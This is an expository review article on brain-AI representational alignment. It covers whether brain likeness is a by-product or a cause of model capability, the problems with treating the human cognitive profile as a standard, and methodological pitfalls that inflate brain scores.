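Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run a large test of this. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed captions of them. The researchers measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, a relative of representational similarity analysis, and averaged each model's scores over the 5% of brain regions it matched best.

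*Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, reports that models that performed better also matched the brain better. The correlation was 0.89 for language models, using a composite of reasoning and knowledge tests, and 0.53 for vision models, using accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Larger models tend to do better on most things, so size could explain much of these correlations. Controlling for size lowers them to 0.54 and 0.31. Squaring these figures shows that brain alignment accounts for about 29% and 10% of the variation in performance that size leaves unexplained.

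The language result also needs careful interpretation because nobody in the scanner was reading or listening. It reflects how models and people represent the content of visual scenes, as the abstract of the ICML version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* acknowledges. Shen and colleagues compare their findings to convergent evolution, in which octopuses and vertebrates developed camera-like eyes separately. Language models are a less clear case because they learn from text written by people and could inherit some of their brain likeness from it.

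Centred kernel alignment is also one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to rise with width. But when Shen and colleagues checked nearest-neighbour measures, which are less affected by width, the models' rankings changed little.

### What the Granger tests show

Shen and colleagues also followed two families of models through training. In the language models, brain alignment began to rise after 1% of training and levelled off about 10% of the way through, when scores on two language tests were only about half their maximum. In the vision models, alignment reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of training, while accuracy rose more slowly.

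The group then applied Granger tests, which economists devised to find out whether the past of one quantity helps to forecast another. To test whether brain alignment *A* helps to forecast performance *P*, a researcher first predicts performance from its own past:

*P*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + … + error

and then adds the past of alignment:

*P*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + … + *c*₁*A*ₜ₋₁ + … + error

If the second forecast is better by more than chance would explain, researchers say that alignment "Granger-causes" performance. The researcher then swaps alignment and performance and repeats the test. Past alignment helped predict performance in 9 of 10 cases, and past performance helped predict alignment in 3.

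A Granger causality test shows whether one quantity helps to forecast another, which doesn't establish that the first causes the second. SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, gives the example of a central bank decision that moves interest rates within a day and share prices over a week. Interest rates will then help to forecast share prices even if they have no effect on them. Training could work in the same way, because each update changes the whole network. If general visual or semantic features form early and the ability to answer test questions forms late, alignment will predict performance whether or not it contributes to it. Counting only fully correct answers adds to the delay, because the score can stay flat while the model gets closer to the right answer. The standard Granger test also assumes that quantities fluctuate around a stable level, whereas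 training curves mostly climb.

In the middle layers of the language models, brain alignment rose during the first 10% of training and then declined moderately while performance kept improving, which counts against a simple causal link between the two. The group has also become more cautious in its wording. In the 2025 paper, it suggested that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to capability, while in the ICML abstract it calls them a "robust early-emerging correlate of learning".

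### A property that could explain both

If brain alignment and capability rise together without one causing the other, something else should drive both. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* proposes local intrinsic dimension as a candidate. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is roughly the number of directions in which they spread out, even if many more numbers describe each point. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, so its dimension is 2, and about eight times as many in a solid block, so its dimension is 3. Local intrinsic dimension is measured this way among an image's nearest neighbours in a model's representation.

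The study used fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset, as Shen and colleagues did, but scored vision models with ridge regression. Brain alignment, ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the most accurate model all rose together. Models with lower local dimension tended to score higher on all three, though this relationship weakened as the neighbourhoods used to measure dimension grew. Larger models and models with more training data had lower local dimension, which fits Huh and colleagues' idea that scale favours simple solutions. On this account, scale simplifies the local geometry, which makes models both more accurate and more brain-like. But the links from local dimension to accuracy and brain alignment are correlations, so low dimension may be another by-product of good training rather than a cause of either.

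### Progress without brain recordings

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) attributes the past decade's progress in AI almost entirely to scale, helped by transformers, an architecture that suits the parallel processing of modern chips. GPT-6 Astra, which according to Faisal can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, belongs to this line of development. No developer of a leading system has said that it used brain recordings to build it. Neuroscience did supply the original idea of an artificial neural network, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 model of nerve cells. But using that idea is very different from training on brain data.

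This is good evidence that AI could get this far without brain recordings. It is weaker evidence that recordings would not help, because nobody has tried them at a comparable scale, and Huh and colleagues say that scaling may be sufficient without being efficient. It also doesn't show that today's leading systems are brain-like. Shen and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters whose internal activity anyone can record, but outsiders cannot record the internal activity of closed models.

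### Better classifiers that match the brain less well

The by-product view predicts that brain alignment should keep rising with capability. In vision, several studies have found that it stops rising, and two have found that it falls.

Linsley and colleagues examined how well models on Brain-Score predict neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. The best scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the top models explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and then declined. A second set of macaque recordings showed a similar reversal across hundreds of models. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. In a third comparison, people marked the parts of an image they considered important for recognising the object. The most accurate models relied on different parts,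 including backgrounds and textures.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested whether the same images are hard for models and monkeys to classify. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a system's activity that best separates the two and noted where each image fell along it. Images near the middle are hard for that system to classify. They then correlated these positions between systems within each category, so that simply telling cars from planes would not raise the correlation. Two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, while 43 ImageNet models averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. More accurate models tended to match the monkeys less (a correlation of −0.70). Thirteen models with larger or more varied training sets averaged only 0.24.

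Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models themselves, varying architecture, size and the amount of data. They fitted these curves, with *C* standing for training compute in units of 10¹³ operations:

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^−0.16

match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^−0.06

The behavioural score measures whether a model confuses the same objects as primates do. At 10¹⁹ operations, the curves give scores of 0.42 for neurons and 0.39 for behaviour. A thousand times more compute would raise the neural score only to 0.46 but the behavioural score to 0.60, though Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold that far. Models can therefore keep becoming more human-like in their mistakes after their match to neurons has nearly stopped improving.

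*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended this work to eight data sets from humans and macaques, recorded with electrodes, fMRI, EEG and MEG. Brain alignment levelled off in all of them. Adding training images raised alignment more than adding parameters did. Architectures' scores differed widely after little training but became similar with more.

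### Why the results differ

| Study | Vision models | Brain data | Measure | Match as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 594 pretrained | Human fMRI | Similarity structure | Rises, with diminishing returns |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600, many with little training data | Macaque electrodes | Encoding models | Levels off |
| Gokce and colleagues | Over 600, plus larger pretrained ones | Human and macaque | Encoding models | Levels off |
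| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of pretrained | Macaque electrodes | Encoding models | Rises, then falls |
| Qian and colleagues | 43 pretrained | Macaque electrodes | Decision variables | Falls |

The difference between humans and monkeys probably isn't the main reason the results differ. Gokce and colleagues applied one method to both species and saw the same levelling off. Qian and colleagues found a fall where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau, even though both groups used the same recordings from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

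The choice of measure matters more. The encoding studies credit a network with any information a regression can extract, while Qian and colleagues count only information that separates the categories. A network could contain everything a monkey's neurons convey about a plane and still base its answer mostly on the sky behind it. Qian and colleagues also took activity from the layer just before the output, whereas the encoding studies chose the best layer for each brain region. If the last layers of accurate networks have specialised in ImageNet's categories, using the layer before the output would lower those networks' scores more than choosing the best layer would.

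The correlation also depends on the range of models a study includes. Gokce and Schrimpf included networks trained on one image per category, and almost any improvement on those brings a better match. Qian and colleagues compared only fully trained networks. If the match rises steeply as models improve and then flattens or dips, the correlation will be positive across the full range but weak, absent or even negative among the best models. This may explain why Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 while Linsley and colleagues found a decline, although both used the same public library of vision models. Linsley and colleagues also drew their trend lines through the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, not through all of them.

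It is unclear whether brain match levels off or falls among the most capable vision models. Either way, the view that brain likeness is a by-product of capability holds up well as vision models go from poor to good, but poorly as they go from good to excellent. The evidence on language models shows no comparable reversal, but it is thinner. All of this evidence depends on whether the scores measure brain likeness.

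### By-product or cause

To test whether brain alignment contributes to capability, researchers have to change alignment while keeping the rest of the training the same. Comparing finished models or looking at the order of events during training cannot settle the question. If alignment contributes, training on real brain recordings should improve a model more than training on a shuffled control, in which the recordings are paired with the wrong stimuli. Training a model to be less brain-like should also harm it more than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. If alignment is only a by-product, the real recordings should help no more than the shuffled ones.

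The first results are mixed. When Gokce and colleagues trained a vision transformer further on neural data, its average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain in alignment was so small that this is a weak test of whether alignment improves performance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. It compared each head's similarity to brain activity recorded during a sequence-completion task with how much the model's performance on that task depended on the head. The most brain-like heads were not the ones that performance depended on most. The same paper cites a finding by Merlin and Toneva that training a model to be less brain-aligned makes it perform worse. The two findings are compatible, since such training could damage useful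 features throughout the network even if their resemblance to the brain is incidental.

The answer may also differ between abilities. Nearly all of this evidence concerns recognising images and understanding language. Nobody has yet shown that better models become more brain-like in the abilities that most interest Mineault and colleagues, such as noticing that a plan is failing.

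## The case against making the human profile the standard

Even if making AI more brain-like improves it, developers will have to decide how far to go. The human cognitive profile is the pattern of people's strengths, weaknesses and errors across mental abilities. Researchers have given several reasons not to treat it as the standard. AI may be competent in ways that are not human. People differ, so it is unclear whose profile to match. A close match would include human faults and might hold AI back where it already outperforms people. Most of this research concerns how to test language models or whose values they express, so it applies only indirectly to brain-trained AI.

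### Competence by non-human means

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define anthropocentric bias as judging language models by human standards without good reason, and refusing to accept that a competence unlike ours could be genuine. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. For example, a student who knows the material but panics in an exam is competent despite performing badly.

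Millière and Rathkopf call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

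Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model that succeeds by a non-human method has learned only a narrow trick. Millière and Rathkopf's example is addition. A general procedure for adding is competence even if no person adds that way, unlike a table of memorised sums, which is useless for any sum it doesn't contain. A related bias, anthropofabulation, is the tendency to compare AI with an inflated picture of people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while ignoring people's mistakes.

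Researchers who study animals have dealt with these problems for decades, and Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, want AI researchers to borrow their methods. One is to design controls that could prove the favoured explanation wrong. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and then picked the same picture from several choices more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose, instead of simply matching the pictures as a person would. Another principle is to give the subject a fair chance, because an animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its intelligence, as a fish would if asked to ride a bicycle.

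Rane and colleagues applied these principles to GPT-4o and transitive inference, which means inferring "A beats C" from "A beats B" and "B beats C". Given a list of animals in order of size, GPT-4o compared pairs correctly 97% of the time. Accuracy fell to 92% when random strings replaced the animals, and to 78% when the list reversed the animals' real order. Another version, modelled on animal experiments, did not reveal the order through a list or a word such as "bigger". GPT-4o chose between two words at a time and learned from feedback that the first word beat the second, the second beat the third, and so on through seven words. It scored 40% on new pairs, roughly chance.

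Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no general ability for transitive inference. Auxiliary oversight is a risk here too, because the last version of the task also required GPT-4o to work out from 60 rounds of feedback that the items had an order. On the explicit lists, GPT-4o was more accurate on items further apart in the order, as people, pigeons and monkeys are. If Rane and colleagues are right, a system can show a human-like pattern of errors without the general ability that people have.

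Human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking with language, and language models learn from human text, so human abilities are a natural place to start. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, as long as researchers treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for and not as requirements for every competent system. They take no position on whether developers should make AI more human-like. Mineault and colleagues think developers should, but could still accept the whole argument. They object that the mistake in the illegal chess puzzles was alien as well as wrong, and a non-human method could be general within its range and still fail in ways that people don't anticipate.

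### Whose profile

The most detailed brain recordings come from very few people. Datasets with many hours of recordings per person often include fewer than ten people, as Kupers, Knapen and colleagues (2024) note in *Principles of intensive human neuroimaging*. The Natural Scenes Dataset has eight, each of whom looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. BOLD5000, another collection of responses to photographs, has four, and one of them completed only nine of the 15 sessions, according to *Neural correlates of local parallelism during naturalistic vision*. The table shows the datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues used for TRIBE v2.

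| Dataset | Use in TRIBE v2 | People | fMRI hours | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNeuroMod | Training | 4 | 269 | 67 |
| Wen2017 | Training | 3 | 35 | 12 |
| Lebel2023 | Training | 8 | 86 | 11 |
| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 62 | 6 |
| NNDb | Testing | 86 | 161 | 1.9 |
| LPP | Testing | 112 | 180 | 1.6 |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 179 | 1.0 |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 147 | 0.5 |

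Four people supplied 60% of the training hours. TRIBE v2's predecessor, which won a 2025 brain-prediction contest against 262 other teams, used data from only four people, a limitation that *TRIBE* (2025) acknowledges. Ordinary brain-imaging studies include more people, but still not many. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* reports a median of 23 people per dataset in that public archive.

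Researchers scan a few people for many hours so they can model each brain in detail. But Kupers and colleagues acknowledge that such data are poorly suited to studying variation across a population. The volunteers also aren't a random sample. Researchers look for people who can lie still, stay awake and produce reliable signals, and who live close enough to keep coming back. Kupers and colleagues warn that this can leave out people with "variable neurocognitive ability". They name no conditions, but requiring stillness and steady attention would plausibly exclude many people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A model trained on the data would then learn little about how neurodivergent people think.

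Averaging over more people can also produce a pattern that fits none of them. Dubois and Adolphs (2016), in *Building a science of individual differences from fMRI*, write that fMRI research had until then mainly looked for general principles by averaging. Suppose half the people in a study solve a puzzle by picturing it, with activity of 1 in region A and 0 in region B, while the other half talk themselves through it, with 0 in A and 1 in B. The average is 0.5 in both regions, which nobody in the study produced.

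Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, tested how much of a reader's response is individual. They used EEG recordings of 30 people reading sentences and predicted the response to each word from the internal activity of the language model Qwen 2.5. For the fast brain rhythms called high gamma, regressions fitted to one person reached an average correlation of 0.183 with new data from that person, while a single regression fitted to everyone reached 0.020. The two approaches did almost equally well (0.234 and 0.231) at predicting the number of times a reader's eyes landed on a word, which depends mostly on the word. Pooling readers therefore hides some individual differences in brain response, though 0.183 is still a weak correlation. The evidence that these differences are stable within a person is weaker, because the tests of stability used pupil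 size, which varies with age and arousal, and compared two halves of one reading session.

The human profile also depends on culture, and most participants in psychology research come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers OpenAI's GPT gave to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with a cultural-distance score.

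Atari and colleagues also asked which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, go together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT answered most like people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. That model is now old, but the differences between people don't depend on it. Mineault and colleagues propose collecting training data from a very similar task, in which people choose the odd one out. Neither pairing is a mistake, so the choice of participants influences which style of thinking the AI learns.

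Brain scores also depend on the participants. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used fMRI data from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* (49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French). LLaMA-2, a model trained mostly on English, reached 0.85 of the noise ceiling for English listeners but 0.50 for Chinese listeners. Baichuan2, which has the same size and architecture but learned from much more Chinese text, reached 0.59 for English listeners and 0.85 for Chinese listeners. Which model ranks as more brain-like therefore depends on whether the benchmark uses English or Chinese speakers. A different institution scanned each language group, but scanner differences would not easily reverse the models' ranking. Guo and colleagues say that virtually all earlier studies of this kind used English.

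The best reply is that people's brains also have much in common. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* reports that the brain areas predicted well and those predicted poorly were broadly the same in all eight people it studied. D'Ascoli and colleagues could adapt TRIBE v2 to a new person with at most an hour of recordings, and it then predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) describes training one speech model on several people's recordings so that it generalizes better to new people. A few people may therefore represent many others reasonably well for seeing pictures and hearing speech. There is less reason to expect this for planning or judging feelings, where people can use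 different strategies.

Another reply is to match each user individually, as Keswani and colleagues propose for decisions that people delegate to AI. Doing this with brain data would make privacy a larger concern. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the pattern of connectivity in a person's brain is unique and stable across sessions. Kupers and colleagues warn that as AI improves, it may become possible to identify people from anonymized recordings. They also advise researchers to collect more kinds of data than they need, since nobody can predict what later users will want. The extra data makes a dataset more useful but complicates consent, because volunteers cannot know how their data will be used.

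### Copying faults along with strengths

People are overconfident, favour their own group and decide badly when tired. Brain recordings aren't labelled to show which activity reflects these faults, so training a model to match all the recorded activity could reward the faults too.

Mineault and colleagues concede that people consistently misjudge their own abilities, but reply that these errors are often reasonable inferences from limited information and that current AI models consistently overestimate themselves. They would choose which human abilities to copy, starting with those AI lacks. But a recording of someone playing Diplomacy may contain both flexible planning and a grudge against another player, and a model trained on it could learn the grudge along with the planning. Their proposal to generate training examples from cognitive models offers more control, because these models have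 explicit settings and a researcher could in principle first turn down the one that represents a known bias.

Keswani and colleagues would leave the choice to the user because they think an AI should follow reasoning the user endorses. They imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but strongly favours graduates of elite universities. An AI trained on her decisions would learn the same favouritism. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking her whether to change the AI or her decisions. In their survey, more than half of participants rated correcting systematic errors or biases as essential or very desirable for self-driving cars and kidney allocation.

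Leaving the choice to the user works best when the user bears the consequences. The manager might look at the evidence and decide that she does prefer elite graduates, and the applicants would have no say. Keswani and colleagues accept that some kinds of reasoning should be off limits. They cite research in which military medics were willing to delegate decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, but medics who ignored group membership often refused to delegate to people who favoured their own group.

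Sampling more of humanity still leaves open which traits AI should copy. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to five language models. They had AI models judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional charters from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa. Models with less WEIRD answers, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give responses that violated these documents. Some models agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

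This is weak evidence that cultural breadth causes the violations. The five models differ in many ways besides culture. The AI judges were also only 91% accurate in manual checks, and a gap of that size could appear if they made more errors on some models than on others. The study's method is more instructive than the gap, because a representative survey can establish what people believe, but Zhou and colleagues needed a separate standard to decide which of those beliefs a model should express.

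Ordinary language models already absorb human faults from human text, and developers try to remove some of them. Atari and colleagues point out that this can make the models less like people, whose natural behaviour includes hateful speech, and that societies disagree about what counts as harmful. Developers and the people who rate answers for them therefore already choose which human traits the models should keep. When AI is trained on brain data, research groups make some of these choices earlier, when they decide which mental activities to record. Kupers and colleagues observe that only a few groups can afford to build the large datasets.

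### Where AI already does better than people

Mineault and colleagues accept that AI is already superhuman in some cases, and training it to match people there could make it worse.

How much worse depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose developers train a model on questions with two possible answers, giving a weight of 1 − λ to the correct answers and λ to people's answers. If a share *q* of people get a question wrong, and the model can fit the data perfectly, the usual training penalty (cross-entropy) is lowest when

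*P*(wrong answer) = λ*q*

Suppose a model is trained on a mix of people's answers and correct answers, with λ as the weight on people's answers. The probability it gives a wrong answer is λ times the share of people who choose that answer, and it will choose the wrong answer only if this probability is above 0.5. When 20% of people are wrong, even a model trained purely on people's answers (λ = 1) gives the wrong answer a probability of just 0.2, so it chooses the right one and does better than a typical person. But when 80% of people make the same mistake, the model will make it too once λ exceeds 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Imitating many people's answers therefore limits a model's accuracy mainly where most of them share a mistake. Matching brain activity affects answers less directly, and no such simple rule covers it.

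Language models may already be becoming less human-like in one respect. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that larger models predict human reading times less well, despite their richer representations, possibly because they can predict words that surprise human readers. Training them to assign those words lower probabilities would make them more human-like but worse at predicting text.

The human example may also limit which methods developers try. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question five common assumptions, including that language models must reason in natural language and that tests made for humans are the right way to evaluate models. They accept that such assumptions are often useful but argue that developers have explored the alternatives too little. Millière and Rathkopf describe one alternative, an experimental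 model that reasons by repeatedly refining its internal state without writing out steps. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more rounds of refinement.

Keswani and colleagues reply that an AI that reasons like its user need not, in principle, be less accurate, and that early attempts have not always lost accuracy. This is convincing when the AI's task is to decide as the user would on reflection, because accuracy then means matching the user's considered judgement. It is less convincing for weather forecasting or debugging code, where the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Keswani and colleagues themselves expect people to care less about human-like reasoning in those areas.

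Mineault and colleagues can largely avoid the ceiling by using human data only for abilities in which people still outperform AI. Developers would then need a measure of success other than human likeness, so that they could tell when a model had overtaken people and drop the human target.

### Four uses of a human standard

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "human standard" to mean different things. Humans can be a source of ideas, as when an engineer borrows a design from the brain and keeps it only if it improves the system. They can set a minimum level that an AI must reach, by any means, before anyone relies on it. They can be a target that developers train towards in the hope of some further benefit. Or they can be a norm, so that any departure from human thinking counts as a defect even if it does no harm.

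| Use | Non-human competence | Whose profile | Inherited faults | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | Search for methods may be too narrow | Matters little | Engineers can drop what doesn't work | None |
| Minimum | Tests may be unfair to AI | Someone must choose whose level counts | No need to copy them | None |
| Target | Training may discourage good methods | Affects what the AI learns | AI may learn them | Likely where people share mistakes |
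| Norm | Any difference counts against the AI | Some people become the model for all | Faults count as correct | Doing better than people counts as a defect |

Mineault and colleagues treat human likeness as a target. The objections about sampling and inherited faults apply fully to their proposal, but experiments can show whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and developers can abandon the target if they don't. A norm is harder to test this way because it makes human likeness part of the definition of success.

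Keswani and colleagues come closest to defending a human standard. They argue that in moral decisions, some people want an AI to reach the right answer for the right reasons. But they want it to reason as the user would when calm, rested and informed, with biases corrected. Recordings of how people actually think cannot supply that ideal on their own.

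## What a high brain score does and does not show

Most of the evidence so far relies on taking brain scores at face value. A model and a brain could match because they process a sentence or a picture in similar ways, or because both track something simple, such as sentence length. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. On one set, GPT2-XL accounted for all of the variance that was not noise, and they took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) and found that much of the match had little to do with language.

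### Predicting a sentence from its neighbours

Feghhi and colleagues focused on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, with one image taken after each sentence. Images taken a few seconds apart tend to look alike, whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data, so the training data often included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage.

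Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and the third sentence is in the test data. A regression can predict the third response correctly by averaging the second and fourth, which requires only information about which sentences were close together. Feghhi and colleagues built a model containing just that information. It has no words, only a feature for each sentence that is also slightly active for neighbouring sentences in the same passage. With shuffled data, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments they examined. It also accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

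GPT2-XL can use the same shortcut because it reads each sentence together with the earlier sentences of its passage, which makes its representations of neighbouring sentences similar. Putting each passage entirely in either the training data or the test data removes the shortcut. When Feghhi and colleagues did this, the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers went from scoring worst to scoring best. The layer scores from shuffled and unshuffled data had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Researchers who used the shuffled scores to find the most brain-like layers would have picked the wrong ones.

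### Why untrained networks score well

The 2021 study also found that language models with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well. Some researchers inferred that the transformer architecture is brain-like even before training. Feghhi and colleagues traced the random-weight models' performance to each sentence's length and its position in the passage.

Before training, GPT-2's activity already reflects a sentence's length and its position in the passage. GPT-2 contains a function that lets positive numbers through and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so its average output is slightly positive. Researchers add up the activity for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences tend to have larger totals. If each word contributes 0.1 on average, an 8-word sentence totals 0.8 and a 16-word sentence totals 1.6. GPT-2 also adds a list of numbers to each word according to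 its place in the text. These numbers are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so the opening sentences of different passages have part of their activity in common.

A regression using only length and position predicted brain activity better than any regression that included the untrained network. Adding the network significantly improved the prediction for fewer than 2% of voxels, and for none after correction for the number of voxels tested.

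Training does add something to the score. For trained models, Feghhi and colleagues found that length, position and static word embeddings explained most of the score. A static embedding represents a word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. Word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. Static embeddings carry meaning, so this part of the match is real, but a model can achieve it without grammar. For example, "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their static embeddings have the same sum.

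Researchers disagree about how far these problems extend beyond three older data sets. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of models and recordings. It reports that position and word rate (the number of words heard or read in a given time) did about as well as trained language models on the data tested. It also acknowledges that many studies avoid these mistakes. A review of the paper, posted on the page *Open reviews* (2025), agrees that shuffling is an error for almost any data recorded over time, but says the affected results are in "a particular thread of papers".

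*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) offers a more direct defence. The correlations between language models and fMRI data survived when Parra reduced the number of dimensions or used other measures of similarity, and they appeared only for models trained on human language. Position alone does not easily explain that last result, but shared word meanings would explain it well enough.

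*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, so the match is unlikely to be a fluke of one data set. But if the match came from predicting words as the brain does, the pattern of brain scores across layers should track how surprising each word is. It did not, nor did it track a measure of how much each layer compresses information. The study concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought but less informative about shared computation.

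### What a flexible regression can find

The work of Qian and colleagues suggested that a regression can pick up information in a network that the network doesn't use, even when the test data are clean. The network may also have acquired that information differently from the brain.

In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) used models trained only on language to predict activity in the visual cortex of people and macaques as they looked at 1,000 captioned photographs. The pattern of results was markedly similar in both species. Since macaques have no language, the match can't show that language shaped the visual system. Conwell and colleagues attribute it to regularities in the visual world that also appear in what people write. This is close to the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe, but it is convergence of content. A caption and a macaque's neurons can both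 distinguish a beach from a kitchen even if they came to do so in different ways.

A network's score can also change while its behaviour stays the same. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) adjusts a network's weights without changing its outputs. Applied to the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, the method moved its score for the macaque inferior temporal cortex between 0.618 and 0.719. Most of that range came from fitting the particular images and recording sites used to guide the adjustments. On other images and sites, the range was 0.039. This remaining difference can be a real difference in internal representation, which a brain score is supposed to measure. But a developer who gained 0.039 this way would have a model that gives the same answers as before and generalises no better.

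Critics have also suggested that regression favours networks whose activity spreads over many dimensions, because they give it more features to combine. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reply that dimensionality does not generally predict scores. For example, a simple recurrent network predicts neural activity in the rodent entorhinal cortex well, although its own activity has few dimensions. They also reject a claim by Malhotra and Bowers that models match the inferior temporal cortex disproportionately because they process backgrounds. Neurons there respond to more than an object's category, so a good model of them should too. This is a fair defence of the score as a description of the region, but it gives less support to using the score as evidence that a model recognises objects as monkeys do.

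*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested whether flexible fitting can identify the model that produced a set of choices. It fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices in an odd-one-out task, then used each model to generate artificial choices and checked whether the fitting procedure picked out that model. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the choices. The data were judgements rather than brain recordings, but encoding models use the same kind of linear fit.

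### As similar as two brains

A brain score has no natural pass mark. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should pass if it is as similar to a brain as two brains are to each other, and if its behaviour meets the same standard. They call this the NeuroAI Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its behaviour from a human's.

A researcher chooses a measure of similarity and uses it to calculate the distance between each pair of animals or people, then between the model and each animal or person. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

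A test with few animals can easily miss a difference. Suppose there are two monkeys and a measure that works in both directions, giving two monkey-to-monkey distances and two model-to-monkey distances. There are six ways to choose which two of the four distances belong to the model, so the model would have the two largest by chance one time in six. Since the usual threshold is one in twenty, no model could fail this part of the test, and the result would depend entirely on the comparison of averages. Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make their test too lenient, and want researchers to record more neurons, stimuli and repetitions.

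By this standard, vision models do well in some regions. Feather and colleagues estimate that they reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, and nearly as much in mouse visual cortex. Models fall well short in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, which researchers have studied using tasks that involve predicting what happens next. They have also not reached the standard for human hearing or language. The behavioural half of the standard is even harder to meet. Feather and colleagues cite many tests that vision models fail, including those in Bowers and colleagues (2023), and conclude that no existing model of the whole brain would pass.

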